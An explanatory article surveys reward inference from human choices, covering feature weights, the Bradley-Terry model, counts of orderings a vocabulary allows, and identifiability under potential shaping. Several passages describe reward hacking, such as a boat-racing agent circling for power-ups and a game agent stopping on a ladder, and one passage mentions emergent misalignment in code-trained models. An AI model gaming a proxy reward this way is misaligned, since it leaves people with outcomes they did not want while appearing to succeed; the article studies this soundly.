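# When splitting human values into features makes reward inference easier, and when it makes it harder

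## Reward inference, features and weights

Reward inference means estimating a person's reward function from what they do, choose or rate. A reward function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Very many reward functions could explain a person's behaviour, so researchers usually restrict the candidates in advance. A common method is to describe each outcome by a list of features, which are measurable properties such as the price of a flight or the length of an answer, and to estimate only how much each feature counts.

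### Why infer a reward instead of writing it down

Reward inference is unnecessary in chess. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a designer can assign 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to the rest. These rewards capture what the player wants, because a player protects the queen only in order to win.

A reward function for driving is hard to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) noted that drivers balance many things, including following distance, clearance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function has to give each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence. They reported that engineers often adjusted the reward by hand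 until the behaviour looked right.

The rules of chess determine who won, and a program can check many answers in mathematics or coding against a rule, but no rule measures the quality of most written text, such as whether a reply was helpful or a summary was good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore describes text generation as a decision problem without a reward function, which developers have to supply from human data.

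A program can copy what people do without inferring a reward, but the policy it learns (a rule that picks an action in each situation) is tied to the conditions in which people demonstrated it. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment can make such a policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and a program can work out new behaviour from it.

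### Demonstrations and comparisons

The older kind of data is the demonstration, in which someone good at a task performs it. The learner then looks for a reward function that best explains the performance. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they also encountered the problem that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

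People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Few could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, for example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons instead of demonstrations. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula.

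The same method became a standard part of training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

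*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two clips shown, while in a demonstration they are all the courses of action the person could have taken. In both cases, the analyst assumes that the person tends to pick options with higher reward, with some noise. A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chose it over many alternatives. But nobody sees the full set of alternatives, so the analyst has to guess it, and a wrong guess may lead them to infer the wrong reward.

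### Weights, and a choice between two flights

The simplest reward built from features is a weighted sum:

r(x) = w1 f1(x) + w2 f2(x) + ... + wd fd(x)

Here x is an outcome, f1 to fd are its d features, and w1 to wd are their weights. The size of a weight is how much the feature counts, and its sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. The feature vocabulary is the full set of features that may be used to write the reward.

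A traveller might care about price (in hundreds of dollars), duration (in hours) and number of stops, with weights of −1, −0.5 and −2. The weights are negative because the traveller wants less of each feature.

| | Price | Duration | Stops | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | |
| Flight A | 3 | 6 | 1 | −3 − 3 − 2 = −8 |
| Flight B | 5 | 4 | 0 | −5 − 2 − 0 = −7 |

Flight B costs $200 more but still ranks higher. The weights work as exchange rates, so this traveller would pay $50 to save an hour and $200 to avoid a stop. Once a booking program has the weights, it can rank flights that the traveller has never seen.

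Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a game this way in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They described each flight by eight features and gave one player a hidden linear reward. That player asked for flights in ordinary language, and the other had to infer the first player's preferences well enough to choose from new sets of three flights. Both the flight requested and the wording of the request were useful evidence. If the JetBlue flight was also the expensive one, a player who asked for "the JetBlue flight" had mentioned the airline rather than the price, which suggests that the airline mattered to them.

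Real choices are not perfectly consistent, so a model of them needs some room for error. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers x to y as

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(x) − r(y), an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. For the two flights, the difference is −7 − (−8) = 1, so the traveller picks B with a probability of about 0.73 and A with a probability of about 0.27. Doubling all three weights would leave the exchange rates unchanged but raise the probability of picking B to 0.88, so the overall size of the weights represents how consistently the person chooses. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players'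 ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward.

Only the difference in rewards enters the formula, which is one of several limits on what choices can disclose about the weights.

To infer the weights, the learner uses the formula in reverse, looking for weights that would have made the traveller's recorded choices likely. Suppose the traveller picked B, and the learner's first guess has the right weights for price and duration but a weight of zero for stops. Flight A now scores −6 and B −7, so the guess gives the observed choice a probability of 0.27. The standard measure of misfit is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 1.31 for this guess and 0.31 for the true weights. A fitting procedure changes the weights step by step to reduce the average misfit over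 all the recorded comparisons. If the traveller never made mistakes, a single choice of B over A would exclude every set of weights for which 2w1 − 2w2 − w3 is negative. Jeon and colleagues picture this as a flat cut that divides the space of possible weights in half.

The linear form also simplifies learning from demonstrations. The total reward for a drive multiplies each feature's total, such as time in the right lane or number of collisions, by its weight and adds the results. Abbeel and Ng saw that a program that matches the expert's feature totals must earn about the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until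 the margin is nearly zero.

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a highway simulator, using two minutes of driving as the demonstration for each of five styles. For a careful driver who preferred the right lane, the algorithm assigned a weight of −0.077 to collisions and +0.032 to the right lane. For a driver who was trying to hit other cars, it assigned collisions a weight of +0.234. These weights make sense, but the algorithm is guaranteed only to match the quality of the demonstrated driving, not to recover the true weights.

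A reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of named features. Christiano and colleagues had no hand-made features for Atari games, so they trained a neural network to compute a reward directly from the screen. The usual reward model for language models, called a scalar reward model, likewise takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, a small linear layer computes that number from the network's internal representation of the text. The reward is therefore still a weighted sum, but of unnamed quantities learned in training. Other reward models score attributes such as helpfulness and correctness separately, then combine the scores.

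### Optimising the reward, and reward hacking

People usually infer a reward in order to act on it. A booking assistant can score every available flight and choose the best. A language model has far too many possible answers to score them all, so developers have it generate some, score those with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the one they started with. Lambert explains that they do this because the learned reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimising it hard tends to produce answers that score well but aren't what people want.

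Reward hacking means scoring higher under the learned reward while doing worse under the true one. In the standard example, a program playing a boat-racing game was rewarded for collecting power-ups, and it spun in circles to collect them instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The guess that ignored stops is hackable in this sense, because an assistant using it would book flight A when the traveller is better off on B.

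The definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, any two reward functions that order policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. The proof shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not whether a given training run will make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. Experiments have shown this more than once, with both rewards rising together for a while before the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps rising.

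A reward model learned from people can still be a poor proxy, even when every label in its training data is correct, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Van Roy describes a case from Christiano and colleagues' work on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained program climbed the ladder and stayed at the top. Van Roy's explanation is that people judge a short clip partly by where it seems to be heading, whereas the fitting procedure attributes the reward to what is in the clip. On this account, the program was rewarded for being on the ladder itself, although the ladder was only a means to the key.

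### One hard problem or two

A reward model that learns directly from raw data has to learn what matters and how much it matters at the same time. Decomposition splits this into two problems, finding the features and finding their weights. It helps only if solving both is easier than solving the original problem. The flight example leaves out the work of finding the features, because price, duration and stops were given in advance.

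Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, measured how much human input a robot arm needs to learn features and then to learn how they combine. In their example, a person wants the robot to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. One demonstration doesn't show whether the person cares about the laptop, keeping the cup upright or moving in curves, and a flexible network needs many varied demonstrations to distinguish these possibilities. Bobu and colleagues therefore had people teach each feature separately. To teach distance from the laptop, a person starts the arm directly above it and guides the arm outwards. The robot learns only that the feature gets weaker along the way. After about ten such movements per feature, the robot needed one to three full demonstrations to learn how the features combine.

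The rival method learned the whole reward from 10 to 30 demonstrations and a raw 27-number description of the scene. When the true reward depended on one very simple feature, it produced movements as good as the divided method's. With two or three features, the divided method came closer to the true reward and produced better movements, provided that experts had taught the features.

When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from novices in a simulator was still enough to outperform the rival method. When novices taught all the features, the advantage was no longer reliable. The comparison favored the rival method, which learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. Still, expert demonstrations of how to combine the novices' features could not make up for the noise in those features.

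## When a feature vocabulary says something and when it can express anything

Describing a reward as linear in features doesn't restrict it until someone names the features. If every outcome has its own indicator feature, equal to 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others, then setting each weight to its outcome's reward reproduces any reward. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) make this point in a remark in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. They study contests such as rangers against poachers, where the poachers' reward depends on what both sides do. With ten patrol routes and ten poaching sites, the construction would need 100 features, one for each combination.

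A vocabulary with a separate feature for each flight is a lookup table. If a traveller picks flight 3 over flight 7, the learner finds out only about the weights of those two flights. A new flight adds a new weight, and earlier choices give no evidence about it. Price, duration and number of stops are useful because they describe every flight, so a choice between two flights is also evidence about flights the traveller has never seen.

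The opposite extreme is a vocabulary with a single feature that equals the true reward, such as "how much this traveller likes the flight". Its weight is 1, so no weights need to be learned, but computing the feature requires already knowing what the traveller wants, which is the original problem. "Overall quality of the answer" comes close to this when developers use it as a feature of text. A useful vocabulary has features that someone can measure without knowing the reward, and it still rules out many possible reward functions.

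### Counting the orderings

The philosopher Karl Popper identified a theory's content with what it prohibits. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that this gave Popper only a partial ranking of theories, and that comparing any two theories requires a numerical measure. For a feature vocabulary, a simple measure is the number of orderings of a set of outcomes that the weights can produce.

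Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked this out for an art judge who scores n paintings by a weighted average of d attributes. The number of possible rankings, Q(n, d), follows the rule

Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n Q(n, d−1)

starting from two orderings whenever there are only two paintings or only one attribute.

With two features, each pair of weights is a point in a plane, and any two flights tie along a straight line through the origin. Ten flights make 45 pairs, so 45 lines cut the plane into 90 sectors. No two flights change places within a sector, so each sector corresponds to one ordering. With more features, the lines become flat cuts through a higher-dimensional space. A new outcome adds n cuts, one for each existing outcome, and each cut splits Q(n, d−1) of the existing regions in two. Together, the cuts add n·Q(n, d−1) regions, which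 is the second term of the rule.

| Features | Possible orderings of ten outcomes | Share of all orderings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1,814,400 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 1 in 40,320 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 1 in 2,083 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 18,990 | 1 in 191 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 557,640 | 1 in 6.5 | 19.1 |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 | all | 21.8 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the count. One answer to "which of these two is better?" provides at most one bit, so finding the right ordering takes at least 7 answers with two features and at least 22 with one feature per outcome. Choosing three features settles about 11 of the 21.8 bits before the traveller answers any questions. Nine features are enough to allow every ordering of ten outcomes, because an ordering depends only on differences in reward.

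These figures assume that the outcomes are in general position, which for three features means that no three lie on a line and no four in a plane. Real flights often break this condition. Four non-stop flights all lie in the plane where stops equal zero, so the count for a list that includes them is below 1,742.

Cover also found that the number of possible orderings doesn't depend on which features the judge uses, although the orderings themselves do. He gave two examples with four paintings and two attributes. If the paintings form the corners of a quadrangle, each can rank first under some choice of weights. If one painting lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no weights can rank it first or last. Both arrangements allow exactly 12 of the 24 orderings.

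A flight of middling price and duration can be like that inner painting. If a traveller likes it best, perhaps because it is neither very expensive nor very long, no weights on price and duration can represent that preference.

The count therefore measures how many orderings a vocabulary rules out, but not whether the true ordering is still allowed. Two random numbers attached to each flight also allow 90 orderings, and the traveller's true ordering would be among them only by luck. An informative vocabulary has to rule out many orderings while keeping the true one, or one close to it.

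### Near misses, and why counting parameters can mislead

Counting exact orderings treats a near miss like a complete failure. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure closeness instead. They generate random data, fit the model to it, and compute the model's error as a fraction of a naive rule's error. The average fraction is the model's restrictiveness. A value near 0 means the model can closely fit almost any data. They pair restrictiveness with completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves on real data.

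The main test case is cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles. Participants had stated the sure amount of money they would accept in place of each of 25 lotteries. The version of the theory with three free parameters was 95% complete on these data, but its restrictiveness was only 0.29, meaning that it also captured on average 71% of the possible improvement on random data. The only conditions on the random data were that values stay within the range of the prizes and that better lotteries get higher values.

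| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the value of money, and two for the weighting of probabilities | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| The two for the weighting of probabilities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Curvature of the value of money | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The model was flexible even though it had only three parameters. Dropping the curvature parameter lowered its completeness by four points and made it much more restrictive. It makes sense to test a proposed feature the same way, by measuring how much it improves the fit to real choices and how many imaginary choices it also lets the model fit. Good fit alone doesn't show that a feature is informative, since a lookup table fits perfectly.

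### Restrictions that carry information

A long list of features can still restrict the possible orderings, as a short list does, if most of its weights are zero. Twenty features with free weights allow every ordering of ten outcomes. If only two of the twenty matter and we don't know which, there are 190 possible pairs with 90 orderings each, so at most 17,100 orderings. Identifying one of them takes at most 14.1 bits, about the same as with four features that all matter. Not knowing which two features matter adds at most 7.6 bits.

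Knowing the signs of the weights also rules out some orderings. Nearly every traveller wants a lower price and a shorter trip, so a flight that is both cheaper and faster than another must rank above it. The size of the weights matters only for pairs in which one flight is cheaper and the other faster, so ten flights have at most 46 possible orderings instead of 90. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) applies the same geometry to ranked lists. In its worked example, two attributes with non-negative weights allow 11 rankings.

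Signs do not help with a feature such as departure time, where most people want neither 5 a.m. nor midnight. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) analyse a model in which a person has an ideal point and ranks outcomes by their distance from it. With two features, their version of the recursion gives 916 orderings of ten outcomes, so the model allows for a preferred middle value and still excludes more than 99.9% of all orderings. For n outcomes and d features, the number of orderings in their model grows roughly as n to the power 2d, far more slowly than the number of all orderings.

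The largest reductions in what must be learned often come from limiting interactions, where the value of one feature depends on another. For example, three yes-or-no features of a flight (whether it is non-stop, includes a checked bag, and has a refundable ticket) describe eight kinds of flight, which a traveller could rank in 40,320 ways. If the features don't interact, so that each adds a fixed amount to the reward, 96 rankings remain. If we also know that the traveller values each feature, 12 remain. If we know the features' order of importance too, 2 remain, depending on whether the two less important features together outweigh the most important one.

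The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists this last number as 14 for four features and 516 for five. Four features give 16 kinds of flight and about 21 trillion orderings, of which 5,376 need no interactions.

Accounting for interactions between features quickly removes this advantage. A learner can represent interactions by adding products of features, such as "non-stop and refundable". For the eight kinds of flight, adding three products of two features and one product of all three to the original three features gives seven. By Cover's result, seven features allow all 40,320 orderings.

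Economists have found the same pattern in consumer choice. Their weakest assumption is that people maximise some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good. Choices violate this assumption only if they form a cycle, for instance when a shopper buys bundle A when B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measured what share of all possible choices the assumption permits. In an example with two budgets, it was 82% with two goods and about 95% with three. They proved that, for any fixed number of observations, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. This is because a cycle requires spending to be heavily weighted towards particular goods, and almost every way of dividing a budget among many goods spreads it thinly.

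The assumption that people have consistent preferences therefore rules out almost nothing in a rich setting. Ruling out more requires further assumptions about what interacts with what. One is that preferences within a group of goods don't depend on what the shopper buys outside it. A stronger one is that the utilities of the groups add up. Such assumptions narrow the permitted set, but Crawford and Tian found that the remedies they examined can slow but not eliminate the loss of content as the number of goods grows.

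Beliefs about the likely size of the weights can exclude more than the formula does. Einsiedler shows this in a toy problem with two predictions between 0 and 1, measuring restrictiveness on a scale where 0 excludes nothing. Requiring the second prediction to be at least as large as the first, and at most 0.7, gives 0.08. A formula linking the two raises the figure to 0.19. A prior, which states how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, raises it to 0.58.

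Einsiedler then took priors from published estimates and tested them on the choices of 179 people in Zurich, without fitting anything to those choices. The prior for cumulative prospect theory achieved 66% of the completeness that fitting achieves, and the prior for expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, achieved 85%. The prior for disappointment aversion achieved 3% because, although it was also informative, it favored the wrong parameter values.

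### Weights that change with the situation

The weighted sum depends heavily on the assumption that the weights stay the same everywhere, which is often false. For example, a traveller may pay $50 to save an hour on holiday and $200 to save an hour on a business trip.

The natural fix is to let each weight depend on the context. With only two contexts, the model learns two sets of weights, and holiday choices no longer provide evidence about business trips. The more finely the model divides contexts, the less each choice helps predict others. If every flight counts as its own context, a single feature can express any reward. Flight A had a reward of −8 and a price of 3 (in hundreds of dollars), while flight B had a reward of −7 and a price of 5. A weight on price of −8/3 for A and −7/5 for B reproduces both rewards without using duration or stops. The weighted sum is then a lookup table again,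 with a separate entry for each flight.

A middle course is to keep the weights fixed and let context change the features. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) does this for robots. For each base feature, a learned function takes the feature's value and the surrounding state and returns a new value between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the weights set how much avoiding hot objects matters relative to keeping liquids away from electronics, and the calibrated features represent when each concern applies.

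This separates two questions that free weights combine, but it doesn't guarantee a restriction on which rewards the features can express. Each function takes in the whole state, so a flexible enough one could output the entire reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Any real restriction has to come from how simple the functions are and how the robot learns them.

### Thousands of features in the last layer

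A scalar reward model computes reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's last layer, so it often has thousands of features. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, produces 1,536 for each text. By Cover's result, weights on that many features can put 1,537 texts in general position into any order, so assuming that reward is linear in the features rules out no ranking of those texts.

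Such models nevertheless learn from limited data and generalize to new texts. Much of the information they need to do this is in the representation the network acquired during pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text. Pretraining places texts with similar meanings near each other and makes some distinctions prominent. A learner that favours these distinctions can then find a good reward with few labels.

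Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested an extreme version of this idea. Their task was to judge which of two situations is more pleasant. As the reward, they used the single direction along which the OpenAI model's representations varied most. This reward was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older language model trained on the entire dataset. According to an earlier post on the work, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), the labels were used only to determine which end of the direction was better, which is one bit of information. A weighted sum of the leading 10 to 50 directions was often enough to match the best results at the time.

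So nearly all of the performance on this task came from pretraining. At 74% accuracy, however, about one answer in four was still wrong, and the situations in the dataset were written to differ in pleasantness, which may be why that difference stood out. A commenter under *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* objected that the dataset has little to do with human values, and that finding such a direction is about as relevant as finding one for resemblance to a chair.

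More recent work suggests that the representations do connect general ideas to particular cases. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers applied to a network's internal state, to recognise values in abstract descriptions. The probes also worked on concrete decisions, and the researchers could use them to steer what the model decided.

### Does one "goodness" direction make values simple?

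If a single direction predicts so much, human values might be simpler than people think. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they must be fairly simple for anyone to infer them. It proposes that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels, and that values with a thousand independent dimensions would take an impossible number of demonstrations to learn.

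A commenter cited emergent misalignment as further evidence. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models trained to write code with security flaws also praised Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. One or a few directions inside a model often control this shift, so the commenter inferred that a very small part of the model's internal space underlies its understanding of morality.

Another commenter replied that the number of directions doesn't show how much data a mind would need to learn goodness from nothing. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" as well, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. A direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept, so on this view the direction for goodness points to the concept without describing it.

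The first commenter accepted much of this and proposed an upper limit on the size of the concept. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes and contains a decent approximation of goodness along with much other information. This limit is sound but very loose, since 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten factors would explain most of the variation in how people rank actions. That guess is testable, and if it is right, the weights are easy to learn for anyone who already has the factors.

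The elephant objection succeeds against the claim that values are simple, but it doesn't show that they are hard to infer when the learner has a pretrained model. The researcher Beren Millidge holds that a model already represents human values well before any fine-tuning, and that they "merely have to be given primacy". If he is right, the learner is close to having a single feature that equals the true reward, and the remaining question is whether that feature does equal the true reward.

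If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that the direction tracks goodness. The direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths, in which case a powerful system that pushed hard along it would produce bad results. The supplement adds that a model can have a concept of goodness without acting on it. The first doubt matters for reward inference because, if the direction tracks social approval, a learner can't make it track goodness by changing its weight.

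### Preferences that no reward on states can express

One indicator feature per outcome is enough to express any reward over those outcomes, so what the features can express depends on what counts as an outcome. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state) but not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, however many features it uses.

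One example is the instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid. The agent may go left forever or up forever, but it may not switch. No Markov reward can make the four constant policies better than all the others.

A smaller example of theirs shows why. An agent has two actions, A and B, in each of two states, and must use each action in exactly one state. If "A then B" and "B then A" are both optimal, then A and B are equally good in each state, because the value of an action in one state can't depend on what the agent does in the other. "A then A" is therefore optimal too, although it breaks the task's rule.

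Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a task or establish that none exists. They ran one of them on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. Such a reward existed less often when the acceptable policies were less alike.

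Abel and colleagues suggest using the algorithms to detect when a state description omits something the task needs. On the grid, adding the agent's previous move would be enough, because the reward could then be higher when the agent repeats it. Adding the complete history would let rewards express every ordering of histories, but four possible moves over ten steps already produce more than a million histories. A vocabulary with an indicator feature for each history could again express anything.

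## What choices can and cannot reveal about the weights

A traveller's choice between two flights depends only on the difference in their rewards, so adding 10 to every flight's reward would not change any choice. No amount of data can rule out the shifted reward, but this is harmless because both versions rank all flights the same way. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, apart from harmless changes like this one. Other ambiguities also remain even with unlimited data, and some lead to bad decisions.

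### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a learner watches a traveller fly from London to Lima many times, changing planes in either Madrid or Lisbon. Adding 5 to the traveller's true reward for every flight into Madrid and subtracting 5 for every flight out of it would not change the traveller's behaviour, because a route through Madrid gains 5 and then loses 5. But the altered reward would be a poor guide to planning a holiday, because a trip that ends in Madrid keeps the extra 5.

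This kind of change is called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state. Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In the example, Φ is 5 for Madrid and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. Each state's potential is added to the total on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every course of action from that state.

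Real demonstrators don't always pick the best action, but the ambiguity remains under the usual model of noisy choice. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between those values, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, also gives the converse: if two rewards on states and actions produce the same noisy behaviour in the same environment, they differ only by shaping. This leaves one free number per state. On a grid with 100 squares and four moves, the reward has 400 numbers, and perfect knowledge of one demonstrator's behaviour leaves 100 of them free.

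Economists usually remove this freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In Kang's example, a bus operator decides when to replace an engine, and the analyst already knows the cost of replacement. The operator's choice probabilities give the difference in value between replacing the engine and keeping it. The known cost then gives one equation per state, which is enough to work out the value of every state and then the remaining rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a looser condition that also works, in which the analyst knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. If the assumed reward is wrong, the method returns a shaped version of the true reward, which fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may fail in a new environment.

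### How much each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what many kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. It assumes unlimited data and a learner with the right model of how the person chooses. The table gives some of its results. In every case, the rewards of steps that can never happen are also undetermined.

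| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by someone who acts noisily | Potential shaping, and how a step's expected reward divides among its chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
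| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the overall scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a traveller who picks flight B over flight A 73% of the time values B about 1 more than A. A traveller who never makes mistakes would pick B every time, whether the difference was 1 or 100. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

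The result for fragments also requires very flexible comparisons, including between a single step and no step at all. If all the fragments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), rewards are also easier to identify if people judge fragments by how far the behaviour falls short of the best available than if they add up the rewards within each fragment.

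Rewards learned for language models have a similar free term. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to that prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. These comparisons therefore can't identify the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the question's difficulty. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that Bradley-Terry models identify reward differences only within the range of comparisons in the data.

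Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues found that most of these data sources are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are partly random, because choosing between gambles requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. Using the reward in a new environment is much riskier. If the reward may depend on the state a step leads to, a learned reward can fit the old environment perfectly and still have any value where the new environment behaves differently.

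Combining two kinds of data helps only if they leave different aspects of the reward uncertain. Skalse and colleagues found that most data sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

### How features reduce the ambiguity

A shaped reward remains a candidate only if the features can express it. Expressing the extra 5 for arriving in Madrid requires a feature that marks flights into and out of Madrid. Price, duration and number of stops can't reproduce it for all flights, so a learner restricted to those features can't infer it.

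Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a test that a computer can run. They started from two demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments. For a single demonstrator, the reward has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, λ is the amount of noise, and v(s) is the value of being in state s. The last term is the expected discounted value of the next state. The learner can observe π but not v, and every choice of v gives a reward that fits π.

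With two demonstrators, the two versions of this formula must give the same reward for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, one value per demonstrator for each of the |S| states. Rolland and colleagues proved that the two demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the system's rank, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the number required.

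The test fails if part of the environment changes independently of what anyone does. For example, a firm can't cause an economic boom, so its investment decisions can't show how much it likes booms for their own sake. Adding a bonus for booms to its reward wouldn't change what it does in this economy or any other, so observing more demonstrators can't reveal the size of the bonus.

Rolland and colleagues' main example with features is such a firm. Its state consists of its capital and a measure of productivity that it can't control, each with 20 levels, which gives 400 states. The researchers simulated the firm in two economies, one with more volatile productivity. Without features, the system had 800 unknowns and a rank of 552, so 248 dimensions of the reward were undetermined, only one of which comes from adding a constant to the reward.

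They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The system now had 803 unknowns, which were the three weights and 400 state values for each of the two economies. Its rank was also 803, so it had exactly one solution. The method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The reward could no longer include a bonus for booms, because no weighted sum of the three features equals such a bonus.

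The rank depends on the features and the two economies, not on how the firm behaves. It would still be 803 if the firm actually cared about its reputation or the size of its workforce. Passing the test therefore means that at most one set of weights can be right, but the features themselves could still be wrong.

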